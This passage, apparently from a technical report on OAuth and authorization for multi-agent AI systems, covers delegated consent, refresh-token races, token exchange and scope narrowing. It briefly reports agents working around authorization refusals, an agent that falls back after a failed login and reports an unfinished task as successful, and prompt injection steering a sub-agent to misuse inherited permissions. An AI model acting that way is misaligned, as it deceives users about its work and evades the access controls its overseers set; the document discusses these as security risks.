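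Delegation still leaves the sub-agent stuck if it needs a service that the employee did not approve before leaving. Her employer can approve it instead. Companies commonly use single sign-on, in which employees log in once at the company's identity provider and can then open all its applications. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend this arrangement to connections between applications:

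1. The employee signs in to the agent's application through her employer's identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for access to another service on her behalf. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs a statement that identifies the employee, the application and the service's authorization server.
3. The application sends the statement to that authorization server, which checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time.
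4. The authorization server applies its own rules and issues an ordinary access token.

The employee sees no consent screen for the service. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, when a server rejects a call because the user has no token, Claude carries out this exchange and repeats the call. When the token expires, Claude gets a new signed statement without involving the user. A sub-agent that needs a new service at 11 p.m. can keep working if an administrator has approved the service and the employee signed in to the application earlier.

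Support is growing but patchy. The MCP maintainers declared their version, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable in June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and the first services were Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, though Atlassian described its support as a private beta. In Claude, only the Team and Enterprise plans include the feature. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not support the kind of signed statement used in step 3, so this method appears to be unavailable there. The extension also depends on a document that was still an IETF working-group draft in May 2026, and the IETF can change it.

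An administrator who approves a service for a group of employees and an application cannot know what those employees will ask an agent to do. The Model Context Protocol maintainers present the end of repeated consent screens as the main benefit of this arrangement, and for an ordinary office application it probably is. But with agents, the consent screen was also how an employee learned that a new service was about to receive requests in her name. The signed statement identifies the application but not which of the 20 sub-agents is calling, so the log is hardly more useful than it would be with her own token.

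The method does not replace step-up authentication either. A statement can include the time of the employee's last login and the factors she used, but these details are optional. Anthropic is also testing statements that it signs itself, for customers whose identity provider does not issue them. Those that come from Claude Code, its coding agent, never include these details. A bank that requires a recent two-factor login would then have no evidence of one, and would have to refuse the call or ask her directly.

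### Asking on another device

When a user is away from her desk, a service can ask for her approval through her phone. The OpenID Foundation's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA) is a standard for logins of this kind, which require no action from the user on the device requesting access. The agent sends its request to the authorization server, which notifies the user's phone, where she approves or refuses. The agent can check for the answer at intervals, or the server can either notify the agent that the answer is ready or send it the result directly.

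The slides *Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP* (MCP Dev Summit, 2026) give an example in which an agent requests permission to read one file, a quarterly report. The request expires after 900 seconds and includes a message telling the user what it is for, "MCP agent needs Q3 report". This is much narrower than a permanent grant to read the whole drive. The user must have linked her phone to her account beforehand.

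CIBA predates the current wave of agents, and its working group has recommended the core text as a Final Specification, which the OpenID Foundation will not revise further. It solves the problem of a user who is away from the browser, but the user still has to respond in time. If the employee is asleep, a request sent at 2 a.m. expires at 2:15, and the sub-agent still lacks access. South notes that the agent can work on other things while it waits, which helps if the rest of the job does not depend on the answer.

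A newer draft, the Access Request and Approval Profile, covers what the agent should do in the meantime. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June 2026 that a working group had adopted it. Authorization systems usually return only "allow" or "deny", but under the draft they can also return "not yet", with a list of what is missing. In the Foundation's example, an agent tries to pay a supplier more than a set limit. It receives a reference number for the pending request, so it can leave the payment and resume it later. Once a manager approves, the system applies its rules again before allowing the payment, in case something else has changed. An Okta executive quoted in the announcement says that agents currently respond to a refusal by looking for ways round it. He offers no data, but an agent with a recognised way to wait at least has less reason to do so.

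### How many requests a person can answer

If one call in 100 needs a person's approval, the 20 sub-agents' 18,000 calls an hour would produce 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds. If each request takes a minute to review, keeping up would take three people. Asking only about irreversible calls would not help much, because Anthropic's figure for their share, 0.8%, still leaves 144 requests an hour.

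If nobody answers, there are far fewer requests, but the work stops. If the calls needing approval occur at random and each sub-agent waits for its answer, a sub-agent reaches its first such call after 100 calls on average, or just under seven minutes. After half an hour, each has only about a 1% chance of still working. By then the 20 sub-agents would have made about 2,000 of the 144,000 calls they could make in an eight-hour night, and the employee would wake up to about 20 requests and an unfinished job. To keep the night's requests to no more than ten without stopping the work, the operator would have to require approval for only one call in 14,400.

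South uses the term consent fatigue for what happens when somebody tries to answer every approval request. His example is a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. The agent may make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and move money. If each call needed approval, he argues, the analyst would start approving requests without reading them, and the prompts would make the system less secure while appearing to keep a human in control.

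South argues from a scenario and doesn't measure how often people approve agents' requests or how many bad ones they catch. The MCP maintainers say companies name repeated consent prompts as one of their biggest annoyances, but this doesn't show that people stop reading them. The arithmetic is stronger evidence, because 20 seconds per request is too little time for even an attentive reader to check an unfamiliar payment.

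South proposes that people approve limits instead of individual calls. The analyst or an administrator sets a maximum budget and a list of campaigns the agent may change, and the resource server enforces them on every call. Only unusual requests would go to somebody's phone for approval. South also suggests that users could approve a goal in plain language, such as booking travel for a conference, which an AI system would translate into specific permissions. He argues that the agent would then stay within bounds even if it misunderstood the user. But if the AI system mistranslates the goal, the server will enforce the wrong limits, which the user never approved.

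### Whether existing machine authentication is enough

Programs were logging in to each other without people long before AI agents existed, and five calls a second is a light load for them. Besides client credentials, companies use systems such as SPIFFE, which checks where and how a program is running, issues it a short-lived identity document and renews it automatically. Kasselman and colleagues classify agents as workloads, a general term for running programs, and propose reusing these systems without writing a new protocol.

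ZITADEL states the objection most bluntly, saying that AI agents "didn't change identity". It argues that security teams have always had to establish who is acting, what they may do and what they did, and that agents cause trouble because the last of these has been neglected for years. Kalyanasundaram reaches a similar conclusion from the standards, arguing that OAuth already covers both agents that act for a user and agents that act on their own. He would accept a new mechanism only as a last resort. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, likewise argues that agentic AI needs a strong identity foundation.

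Agents differ from ordinary servers in two ways that weaken the objection, and its own supporters describe both. One is that an agent often acts with a person's authority. Kalyanasundaram notes that a SPIFFE-style identity is better at establishing which service is calling than whom it is calling for. He would combine it with a delegated token that names the user, but few systems yet support such tokens from end to end.

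An agent also chooses its own steps, which makes overly broad permissions more dangerous. In an ordinary program, such permissions usually do no harm until someone steals the credential or a bug uses them. ZITADEL points out that an agent may use all its permissions during normal work.

The objection therefore holds for proving which program is calling. A company that writes its own agents can do this today at any speed and with nobody present. Deciding whether an agent should have a particular permission is a separate problem. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the agent's task into a list of resources and permissions, but their draft doesn't cover how that step works. ZITADEL advises writing the limits down, for example read access to three named repositories for the length of one run. It considers "It needs to read some contracts" only a justification for a limit that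 nobody has written yet. For the evening job, the employee would have to write the limits before she goes home, although she cannot know in advance what steps the work will take.

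## Renewing access when many processes share one login

With one-hour access tokens, an eight-hour overnight job must renew its access about eight times. If all 20 sub-agents work from one login, they also share its refresh token, and many authorization servers treat two uses of the same refresh token as a sign of theft.

### Rotation and reuse detection

A thief who copies a refresh token can obtain new access tokens for everything the user approved. Section 4.14.2 of RFC 9700, the IETF's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, addresses this risk for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as those installed on a laptop. A server that gives these clients refresh tokens must either bind each token to a cryptographic key that the client holds or use refresh-token rotation.

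With rotation, each renewal returns a new access token and a new refresh token, and cancels the old refresh token. The server records which refresh token replaced which. If a thief has copied a refresh token, the thief and the rightful client will probably both present it at some point, and the second to do so will present a cancelled token. The server's check for cancelled tokens is called reuse detection.

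The server cannot tell which of the two is the thief, because both send the same string. Under RFC 9700, the server therefore revokes the refresh token that is still active, here R1. That stops the thief, but the user has to log in again. In the version described in Auth0's *Refresh Token Rotation*, the server revokes the whole token family, meaning every refresh token descended from the original login.

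The requirement does not cover confidential clients, which have their own credentials. They must present those credentials at each renewal, so a stolen refresh token is useless without them. An orchestrator on a company server is usually a confidential client, and an agent on an employee's laptop usually is not. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's stricter OAuth profile for banks and similar services, discourages rotation for confidential clients. Heenan's *Refresh token clause readability* quotes its reasons, that rotation adds no security for these clients and can cause serious operational problems. The first reason is a little too strong, since someone who breaks into the server may copy the credentials along with the token. Atlassian requires a client secret at every renewal but still rotates the tokens.

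### Two sub-agents and one refresh token

Suppose the employee starts the job at 10 p.m., sub-agents A and B read the login from the same file, and the server follows the strict rule.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00.0 p.m. | The shared access token expires. |
| 11:00:00.1 | A resource server refuses a call from A, and A sends R0 to the authorization server. |
| 11:00:00.3 | A resource server refuses a call from B. The file still contains R0, so B sends R0 too. |
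| 11:00:00.5 | The authorization server accepts A's request, cancels R0 and returns R1 with a new access token. |
| 11:00:00.7 | The authorization server reaches B's request, finds a cancelled token and revokes the family, including R1. |
| 11:00:00.8 | A saves R1 and the new access token. B receives an error. |
| 12:00:00 a.m. | The new access token expires. A sends R1, and the authorization server refuses it. |

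The job can look healthy between 11 p.m. and midnight because a self-contained access token keeps working after the revocation, and any sub-agent can still read it from the file. In Auth0's walk-through, too, the rightful client discovers the problem only when its access token expires. The eight-hour job would have run until 6 a.m., so the sub-agents lose six hours of work, or 108,000 calls.

A collision is very likely. Each sub-agent makes a call every four seconds, so all 20 have a call rejected within four seconds of the token expiring. If a renewal takes half a second and the sub-agents call at independent, random moments, there is about a 93% chance that another sub-agent sends R0 before the first has saved R1. If each sub-agent keeps its own copy of R0 in memory and never rereads the file, a collision is certain.

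In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, one process would renew the tokens and save the new ones to disk while another still had the old ones in memory. When the second process judged its copy too old, it sent the refresh token that the first had already used (Chen, 2026, *Fix: proactive auth refresh to reload guarded disk state first*). Chen reproduced this fault with two processes and a mock authorization server, which received the same refresh token twice. After the fix, each process checked the disk before renewing, and the server received the token once.

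### What the failure looks like

A person whose login fails sees a login page, types a password and continues. Traut's *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server* reports that Codex users whose login failed saw a message that "your refresh token was already used" and a request to sign in again. Sub-agents running with nobody at the screen cannot act on that message.

They may also fail to stop. TianPan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task*, an engineer's blog post from April 2026, describes an agent whose request is refused at step 27 of 40. The error passes from the HTTP client to the tool and then to the orchestrator, which may prompt the model to try something else. The model then makes a call that needs no login and succeeds, or treats the task as finished. The user gets a success notice for an unfinished task. The post gives no figures for how often this happens, but the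 mechanism is plausible because the model receives a failed renewal as just another tool error.

The traces differ between services:

- Auth0 records a failed exchange under the code `ferrt`.
- Atlassian returns a 403 error, `invalid_grant`, with the text "Unknown or invalid refresh token."
- Codex repeatedly logged "Failed to refresh token: error sending request", which reads like a network fault. Users found that the messages stopped when they closed the extra processes.

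A single `refresh_token_reused` error is ambiguous. TianPan.co describes a more telling pattern, in which these errors jump whenever an agent starts many parallel calls, and users who never logged out then get a cluster of notices asking them to log in again.

### How providers soften the rule

Legitimate clients try to use the same refresh token at once often enough that many providers keep accepting a replaced token for a while. The figures for Okta in the table below come from *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) by WorkOS, which sells token management. The other figures come from the providers themselves, including Atlassian's *OAuth 2.0 (3LO) apps* and Auth0's *Difference between Refresh Token Reuse Interval and Token Generated in Future Leeway*.

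| Provider | How long a replaced refresh token still works |
|---|---|
| Okta | 30 seconds by default, 60 at most |
| Atlassian | 10 minutes |
| Auth0 | As long as the customer chooses, up to 30 days |
| Shopify, until August 2026 | 1 hour |
| Shopify, since then | Until the app uses the replacement, 30 days at most |
| Microsoft | Until it expires, 90 days for most applications |

Auth0's *Failed Token Exchange Occurs When Reusing an Older Refresh Token* explains that the allowance for reuse covers only the most recently replaced token. If one sub-agent exchanges R0 for R1 and another exchanges R1 for R2, a slower sub-agent that then sends R0 triggers the revocation of the whole token family, even if only seconds have passed.

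Something similar may explain a complaint on Atlassian's developer forum. In the thread *OAuth rotating tokens*, the developer szn describes an add-on that could receive 50 requests at once when a customer opened a page. If the access token had expired, every request tried to renew it within about two seconds. That was well inside the ten minutes, but some still failed. He suspects the slowest requests sent a token that others had already replaced twice. Another developer in the thread says Atlassian built its rotation on Auth0's. Nobody from Atlassian confirmed the explanation, and szn also suspected a fault on Atlassian's side.

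Shopify, which hosts online shops, used to return the same new tokens to any app that repeated a renewal within an hour. In August 2026 a developer asked on its forum, in *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*, whether this would last or Shopify would start revoking access when a token is reused, as in RFC 9700. In the developer's tests, a token that had been used once returned the same pair again, and a token two generations old returned a 401 error. Under the stricter rule, a harmless retry would cut the app off from a shop until the merchant reopened the app, which might never happen. Another developer replied that an hour was already too short, because Shopify's login service had been down for longer than that.

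The developer's worry came partly from confusing two meanings of "public." RFC 9700 requires replay detection for public clients, which have no secret. A "public app" at Shopify is one that any merchant can install, and it normally authenticates with a client secret, so the requirement does not apply to it.

Shopify later replaced the one-hour window with a more generous rule. On 28 August, its *More resilient refreshes for expiring offline access tokens* announced that a used refresh token (R0) would keep working until the app first uses the replacement (R1), for up to 30 days. Shopify's *Access tokens* explains that an app that presents R1 has proved that it received R1, so it no longer needs R0.

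### What the allowance gives a thief

A longer allowance also gives a thief more time to use a stolen token. Curity's *Refresh-token-revocation*, the settings reference for another identity product, warns of this and lists a default of zero. With one-hour access tokens, R0 is valid for up to an hour before the client replaces it, so a ten-minute allowance adds a sixth to the time a thief has. Auth0's maximum of 30 days would add 720 hours.

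The allowance can also keep the server from detecting theft. If a thief uses R0 five minutes before the orchestrator does, a server with a ten-minute allowance treats the second use as a retry. During the allowance, Auth0 switches off breach detection and issues a new refresh token at each exchange, so the thief gets one too. Ory lets operators limit the number of reuses as well as the time, for example to three within 60 seconds. That is enough for a client that retries once or twice, but 20 sub-agents could use up three reuses in under a second.

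Under Shopify's rule, how long R0 stays usable depends on the client's activity. An orchestrator that renews every hour presents R1 after an hour, which retires R0. If a shop's app does nothing for weeks, R0 stays usable for up to 30 days.

Duende Software (2024) argues that rotation is not worth having. A thief with continuing access to the client's storage can watch the tokens change, wait until they stop changing, and use the last one. Nobody else will present that token, so the server has no reuse to detect. In the evening job, the tokens stop changing in the morning, when the sub-agents finish. Rotation also requires the server to write to its database at every renewal, and if the network loses the reply, the user has to log in again. Duende made reusable refresh tokens the default in version 7 of IdentityServer.

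The argument is strong when the thief keeps watching and weaker when the thief copied a token once, from a backup or a log file, because that copy stops working after the next renewal. Duende instead recommends binding the refresh token to a key using DPoP, a protocol in which the client signs a new proof with its private key for each request. A thief who has only the token then cannot use it, and the server does not need to cancel tokens at each use, which removes the race. However, the sub-agents would all need access to the key, which is simple only if they run on one machine.

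### What the operator can do

An operator can avoid the problem by not sharing refresh tokens. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* recommends API keys for automated work. An operator who must use a personal login should keep one credential file per machine or per sequence of jobs, and never share it between simultaneous jobs. If another job renews first and breaks the login, a person has to log in again. Agents that log in as themselves with client credentials don't normally receive a refresh token, so their processes don't compete to renew one.

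If each of the 20 sub-agents had its own login on the employee's account, she would have to log in 20 times before going home. This also doesn't work with every service. Shopify keeps one current token of this kind per app and shop, so a new login invalidates the refresh tokens from earlier logins.

When sub-agents must share a login, the easiest remedy is to renew early and at slightly random times. WorkOS suggests renewing after about 75% of the token's lifetime, plus or minus 5%, which for a one-hour token means between minutes 42 and 48. If each sub-agent picks its own moment in those six minutes and rereads the stored token first, the chance of a collision falls from 93% to about 3% per renewal. Because it renews early, the job renews about 11 times in eight hours, so the chance of at least one collision during the night is still roughly one in four. Early renewal also doesn't help when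 the server revokes an access token before it expires. TianPan.co therefore advises renewing only once and retrying only once after a refusal, so that the agents don't flood the authorization server.

A program can also have the first sub-agent that needs a token start the renewal while the others wait for its result. WorkOS does this in about ten lines of code, but only within one process. If the sub-agents run as 20 separate processes, they can still start 20 renewals.

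Separate processes can coordinate through a lock in a shared database, usually with a time limit so that a crashed process doesn't block the others forever. Each process has to reread the stored token after it gets the lock, or the processes will send R0 one after another. Because of the time limit, two processes can still both renew. In WorkOS's example, worker A takes a ten-second lock and pauses after three seconds for memory cleanup. The lock expires, worker B takes it and renews, and then A resumes and renews as well.

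A has also read a token that is now out of date, and could overwrite the newer one that B saved. To prevent this, the database can keep a version number beside the token and accept a write only if the number has not changed since the worker read it. A's write then changes nothing, and A rereads the row and uses B's token. This protects the stored copy, but the second request has already reached the authorization server and may have triggered the revocation.

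The most thorough arrangement is a single broker, a service that alone holds the refresh token and gives access tokens to the sub-agents. TianPan.co gives this job to the software that runs the agents, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how Codex can fetch its token from an outside helper program. Because the broker handles one renewal at a time, ordinary collisions disappear. But if the broker goes down, the sub-agents can't get new access tokens, and running two copies for safety brings back the race, now between the copies.

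Even a single broker can lose a new token in a crash. Suppose it sends R0, the authorization server cancels R0 and returns R1, and the broker fails before it saves R1. When it restarts, it has only R0, and sending that again looks like theft. Locks and version numbers don't help, because the only copy of R1 outside the server was in the broker's memory. WorkOS concludes that only the provider's allowance covers this case. If the broker restarts within seconds, any of the allowances in the table is enough. If the machine crashes at 2 a.m. and stays down until 8 a.m., Atlassian's ten minutes have passed, but Shopify's current rule still lets the app recover.

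When a renewal still fails, the software has to decide whether to try again, and the error code often doesn't identify the cause. According to WorkOS, Microsoft returns the same error, `invalid_grant`, for an expired token, a disabled user and a changed password, and puts the actual cause in a secondary code. szn's program responds to this error by rereading the stored token, in case another request has already saved a newer one. This works if the request was merely late, but after a family revocation it works only until the newer access token expires.

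### Refresh tokens that outlast their owner's access

A refresh token can also keep working after it should have stopped. OAuth lets each provider decide whether a password change or logout ends a refresh token, and their choices differ.

Atlassian invalidates the refresh token when the password changes, and suggests changing the password back as one way to recover. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* limits revocation to certain products, mainly applications that read mail, and exempts programs written in Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, even if they read mail.

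At Microsoft, whether a password change ends a refresh token depends on the type of client and who makes the change. A confidential client's refresh token survives when the user changes her own password. It also survives an administrator's reset made in the Azure portal, but not one made in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre. Explicitly revoking all of the user's refresh tokens ends refresh tokens of every kind. Microsoft does not cancel old refresh tokens at renewal, so eight hourly renewals leave eight older tokens that may work for up to 90 days unless the client securely deletes them.

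A password change may not reach the authorization server. According to a reply in the Auth0 forum thread *Is it possible to revoke refresh token when user changes password*, Microsoft does not notify Auth0 when users who log in through Microsoft change their passwords, so the customer has to revoke Auth0's refresh tokens separately.

In an interactive application, a refresh token that is still valid matters mainly if somebody opens the application again, but an unattended agent will use it without anyone deciding to. In an example from TianPan.co, a user starts an agent at 9:00 and leaves the company at 9:30. At 9:45 the agent is still working, and every log entry is under the former employee's name. Expiry for inactivity won't stop the agent. At Atlassian, for example, each renewal restarts the 90-day inactivity period.

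TianPan.co proposes that before renewing access, the server or broker check both that the refresh token is valid and that the person who started the job still has authority. If she doesn't, the renewal fails, the job pauses, and her manager or an administrator decides what to do with it. The credential should also last only about as long as the task, so that the evening job's access ends in the morning even if nobody remembers to revoke it. Because the check happens only at renewal, sub-agents can keep working until their current access tokens expire if resource servers validate tokens locally.

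## Passing access on to sub-agents

A broker can hand out access tokens without the sub-agents competing to renew them, but somebody still has to decide what access each sub-agent gets. In the core OAuth text, the client that receives a token is meant to be the one that uses it. An orchestrator departs from this whenever it starts a sub-agent. It can share its own token with the sub-agent, ask the authorization server to exchange that token for a new one, or derive a narrower token without contacting the server.

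### Sharing the parent's token

Sharing needs no extra software, but as with the employee's own token, the log can't show which of the 20 sub-agents made a call.

A shared token also gives each sub-agent all of the orchestrator's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a retrieval agent with a summarising task, which should not inherit permission to write. With a shared token it does, and a malicious instruction in a document it reads could make the agent use that permission.

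On the other hand, an administrator has only one access token to withdraw, but withdrawing it stops all 20 sub-agents, even if only one has gone wrong.

### Exchanging it for one token each

With token exchange, the authorization server issues a separate token for each sub-agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the request. It must contain a subject token, here representing the employee, and may contain an actor token, representing the agent. It may also name a target service and a scope. The subject token's `may_act` field can name a party allowed to act for the employee, so the server can refuse others.

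Suppose the employee starts the job at 10 p.m., and at 10:10 the orchestrator gets a five-minute token for sub-agent 7.

| Field | Orchestrator's token | Sub-agent 7's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Employee | Employee |
| Actor (`act`) | Orchestrator | Sub-agent 7, with the orchestrator nested inside |
| Audience (`aud`) | Authorization server | File service |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read files, write files, send mail | Read files |
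| Expiry (`exp`) | 11:00 p.m. | 10:15 p.m. |

When agents pass work along a chain, the subject and actor fields work as they do for a single agent, except that the server nests each earlier actor inside the current one, the agent now using the token. This records who handed the job to whom. Jones and colleagues require services to base their decisions on the current actor alone and to treat the earlier ones only as information. The file service can therefore log that the orchestrator was involved, but under the standard it can't refuse a call for that reason.

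The audience names the service that should accept the token. If somebody steals the token from the file service and presents it to the mail service, the mail service should refuse it. Scope and expiry work as in any other access token.

Separate tokens increase traffic to the authorization server, but the load is light. With five-minute lifetimes, 20 sub-agents that each use three services need 60 tokens at a time and 720 exchanges an hour, or one every five seconds.

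### How scope should shrink along a chain

Sub-agents can start agents of their own, so the authorization server needs a rule for what each new one gets. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that an agent should have only the permissions that appear both in its parent's token and in its own role:

child's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ child's role

In the next table, the employee hands work to the orchestrator, the orchestrator hands part of it to sub-agent 7, and sub-agent 7 asks another agent to draw a chart.

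| Holder | What its role allows | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Read, write and delete in Sales, Legal and Payroll | The same |
| Orchestrator | Read and write in Sales, Legal and Marketing | Read and write in Sales and Legal |
| Sub-agent 7 | Read in Sales and Marketing | Read in Sales |
| Chart agent | Read and write in Sales | Read in Sales |

The last row matters most. The chart agent is normally allowed to write to the Sales folder. If the server checked only the chart agent's role, sub-agent 7 could get around its read-only limit by asking the chart agent to change a file. Security engineers would call the chart agent a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer permissions uses to do what they could not do themselves. Muruaga wants the infrastructure, never the agent, to calculate the intersection.

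Narrow scopes don't prevent harmful combinations of actions. If one sub-agent may read confidential files and another may send outside email, together they can leak the files while each stays within its permissions. Muruaga therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations and checks each call against everything the session has done so far. Each delegation can add to the list but not remove anything from it.

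Narrowing access is optional in token exchange. Jones and colleagues suggest using the scope field to limit abuse, but in both worked examples in their appendix the new token has the same scope as the old one. South wrote in 2025 that chains of sub-agents had no clear way to narrow access. The end of the chain is a particular problem. South found that MCP had not standardised how a tool's server logs in to the platform behind it, such as Salesforce, and that developers often wrote their own login methods.

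Somebody also has to choose the narrower scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CAPMAS in which this choice may depend on a model, while cryptography prevents later agents from widening the scope. If the model chooses too broad a scope, the cryptography still enforces that scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes as unsettled the question of how to define a task precisely enough for machines while keeping the description understandable to users.

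### What happens when the actor is missing

If the orchestrator sends a subject token without an actor token, the new token names only the employee. This is impersonation, just as if she had pasted in her own token. A mail service that lets employees, but not agents, write to outside addresses would treat sub-agent 7 as the employee and let it write to them.

One omission also makes the record incomplete for the rest of the chain. Suppose the orchestrator leaves out the actor when it gets sub-agent 7's token, and sub-agent 7 then correctly names the chart agent in the next exchange. The chart agent's token records that the employee delegated to the chart agent, with no mention of the orchestrator or sub-agent 7. Somebody investigating a wrong chart would conclude that the employee had asked the chart agent for it directly.

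A delegation chain can also lose the user's identity if a sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the software it runs on, as client credentials do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the transitive delegation problem.

The token exchange standard defines nested actors to record who authorised whom, but it allows servers to leave the actor out. Akram's *Why OAuth and Token Exchange Fail AI Agents* says that token exchange doesn't track this, which is wrong about the standard but fair for servers that omit the actor. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* reports that servers that include the actor represent it inconsistently, and proposes fixed meanings for three fields that identify the registered client, the person who gave the authority, and the actor using it.

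### No lasting link between the tokens

Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. If an administrator revokes the orchestrator's token, the sub-agents' tokens may keep working. Jones and colleagues write that revoking those tokens too can be desirable, but the standard leaves this to each implementation.

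The new token can also outlast the old one. In the two appendix examples, the new tokens expire 50 and 59 minutes after the old ones. Suppose the orchestrator exchanges its token at 10:59, a minute before it expires, and each sub-agent receives a one-hour token. If an administrator withdraws the employee's access at 11:00, the orchestrator can no longer use its token, but the 20 sub-agents can still make almost 18,000 calls before their tokens expire at 11:59. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped as a separate risk. Stopping them takes more than token controls.

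The damage is limited if the sub-agents depend on the parent to renew their access. An exchange doesn't usually produce a refresh token, so a sub-agent needs another exchange when its token expires, and the authorization server can refuse once the parent's token is invalid. With one-minute tokens, as in another of Jones and colleagues' examples, the 20 sub-agents could make at most 300 further calls.

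This protection fails if a sub-agent can use its own token as the subject token for its next one. A server that supports chains has to accept derived tokens for exchange, since sub-agent 7 needs a token for the chart agent. Unless the server also checks the original authority, sub-agent 7 could keep working all night by exchanging its token every 59 minutes. An operator can prevent this by never letting a derived token outlive the original, or by recording each token's parent and checking it at every exchange.

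*Agent-ZTA* (2026) makes a related distinction between the limit of the access an agent was given and the part of that access it may use now. Narrowing sets the limit when the server issues the token, so a sub-agent with a properly narrowed token can keep using it after the reason for the job no longer applies.

### Narrowing a token without the issuer

The orchestrator can also make the sub-agents' tokens itself. A macaroon is a kind of token to which any holder can add restrictions, while nobody can take them off. It uses HMAC, a fingerprint that only somebody with the right key can compute. The issuer has a secret key K and gives the orchestrator an identifier together with the fingerprint s₀:

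s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To narrow the token for sub-agent 7, the orchestrator uses each fingerprint as the key for the next:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "Sales folder")

Sub-agent 7 receives the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. To drop the folder restriction, it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. The file service has K, so it repeats the calculation and accepts the call if the result is s₂ and the call meets both restrictions. Neither party has to contact the issuer, so an orchestrator can start 20 sub-agents at once, even while the authorization server is down.

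Asor (2026) points out in the draft *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that every service that checks macaroons holds the key that creates them. Someone who breaks into the file service could therefore make tokens for any other service that uses the same key. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check tokens without being able to make them. Asor objects that Biscuit has its own data format and a built-in engine for evaluating logical rules, which fit poorly with the formats OAuth already uses.

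Asor and others have therefore written drafts that bring offline narrowing to OAuth. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) proposes a token that lists the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them. From its own token, the orchestrator could derive one that lets a file-reading tool open only the Sales folder. A derived token must expire no later than its parent, which avoids the expiry problem of token exchange.

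A reply on the OAuth mailing list, signed Neil (2026), pointed out a weakness in Niyikiza's design. Deriving a token leaves the parent token valid and unchanged, and only the last token in the chain seems to require proof of a secret key. Neil asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from presenting one of the broader parent tokens. Macaroons don't have this problem, because sub-agent 7 never receives s₀. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties each token in the chain to the key of the client that should hold it, so a copied parent token should be useless to a sub-agent without the parent's key.

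### Comparing the three

| | Shared token | Exchanged tokens | Tokens narrowed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a service can log | One identity for all 20 sub-agents | The employee and the sub-agent, if the server fills in the actor | The sub-agent, if the token is tied to its key or the orchestrator wrote its name in |
| Withdrawals needed to stop all 20 | 1 | 21, counting the orchestrator's token | 1, if every service checks the original |
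| Withdrawals needed to stop only sub-agent 7 | Not possible | 1 | 1, if somebody can identify its token |
| Does the issuer know the tokens exist? | It knows the token but not its 20 holders | Yes, though it may not know which came from which | No |

The total of 21 is based on one token per sub-agent. If each sub-agent needs separate tokens for three services, the total is 61. Neither total includes tokens the sub-agents have passed on, such as the chart agent's token.

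Offline narrowing does well on the second row because each derived token leads back to the original, so a file service that rejects the original's identifier also rejects every token derived from it. But offline tokens are fast because they involve no call to the issuer, which also means somebody has to notify services when the original is withdrawn. An administrator who wants to stop only sub-agent 7 may also have trouble finding its token, since the only record may be in the orchestrator.

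For the evening job, exchange looks like the better choice. The sub-agents run for hours, so a few exchanges a minute add little overhead, and the authorization server keeps a list of what it issued. Offline narrowing suits sub-agents that start and finish within seconds, or that work where they can't reach the issuer.

### Proposals and their status

South and other researchers published an early proposal in January 2025. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as adding credentials and metadata for agents to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, so that organisations can keep their existing login systems. Many other proposals have followed. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the IETF's OAuth working group alone. Anyone can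 submit such a draft, and most of those described above have no official standing.

Identity chaining is the furthest along. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) covers calls from one organisation to another. It uses the same pattern as the employer approvals described earlier, but the client's own authorization server takes the place of the employer's identity provider. The IETF's steering group approved the draft in summer 2026, and by October it was waiting for final editing before publication.

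Schwenkschuster and colleagues close some of the gaps in plain token exchange. Authorization servers need to check that the requested scope is no broader than the original token's. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also recommend, but do not require, that the second organisation not issue refresh tokens, because a client could use them to get new access after the user had logged out of the first organisation or lost her access there.

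A transaction token is a short-lived signed token (five minutes in one example) that accompanies a single request between services inside one organisation. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a record of the first agent, the latest agent and the number of agents so far. The token's scope can only shrink as the request is passed on. The token can also include the lowest level of assurance of any agent in the chain, so a service can refuse a request that passed through an unverified agent. Services cannot base such a refusal on the nested actors in token exchange. The proposal is an individual draft that no working group had adopted by May 2026.

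Raut's draft and token exchange also put different agents in the actor field. When sub-agent 7 makes a call, an exchanged token names sub-agent 7 as the actor. Raut's draft keeps the actor fixed for the whole transaction, so the field still names the orchestrator, and a separate field names sub-agent 7. A service that reads only the actor field would attribute the call to sub-agent 7 or the orchestrator, depending on the kind of token.

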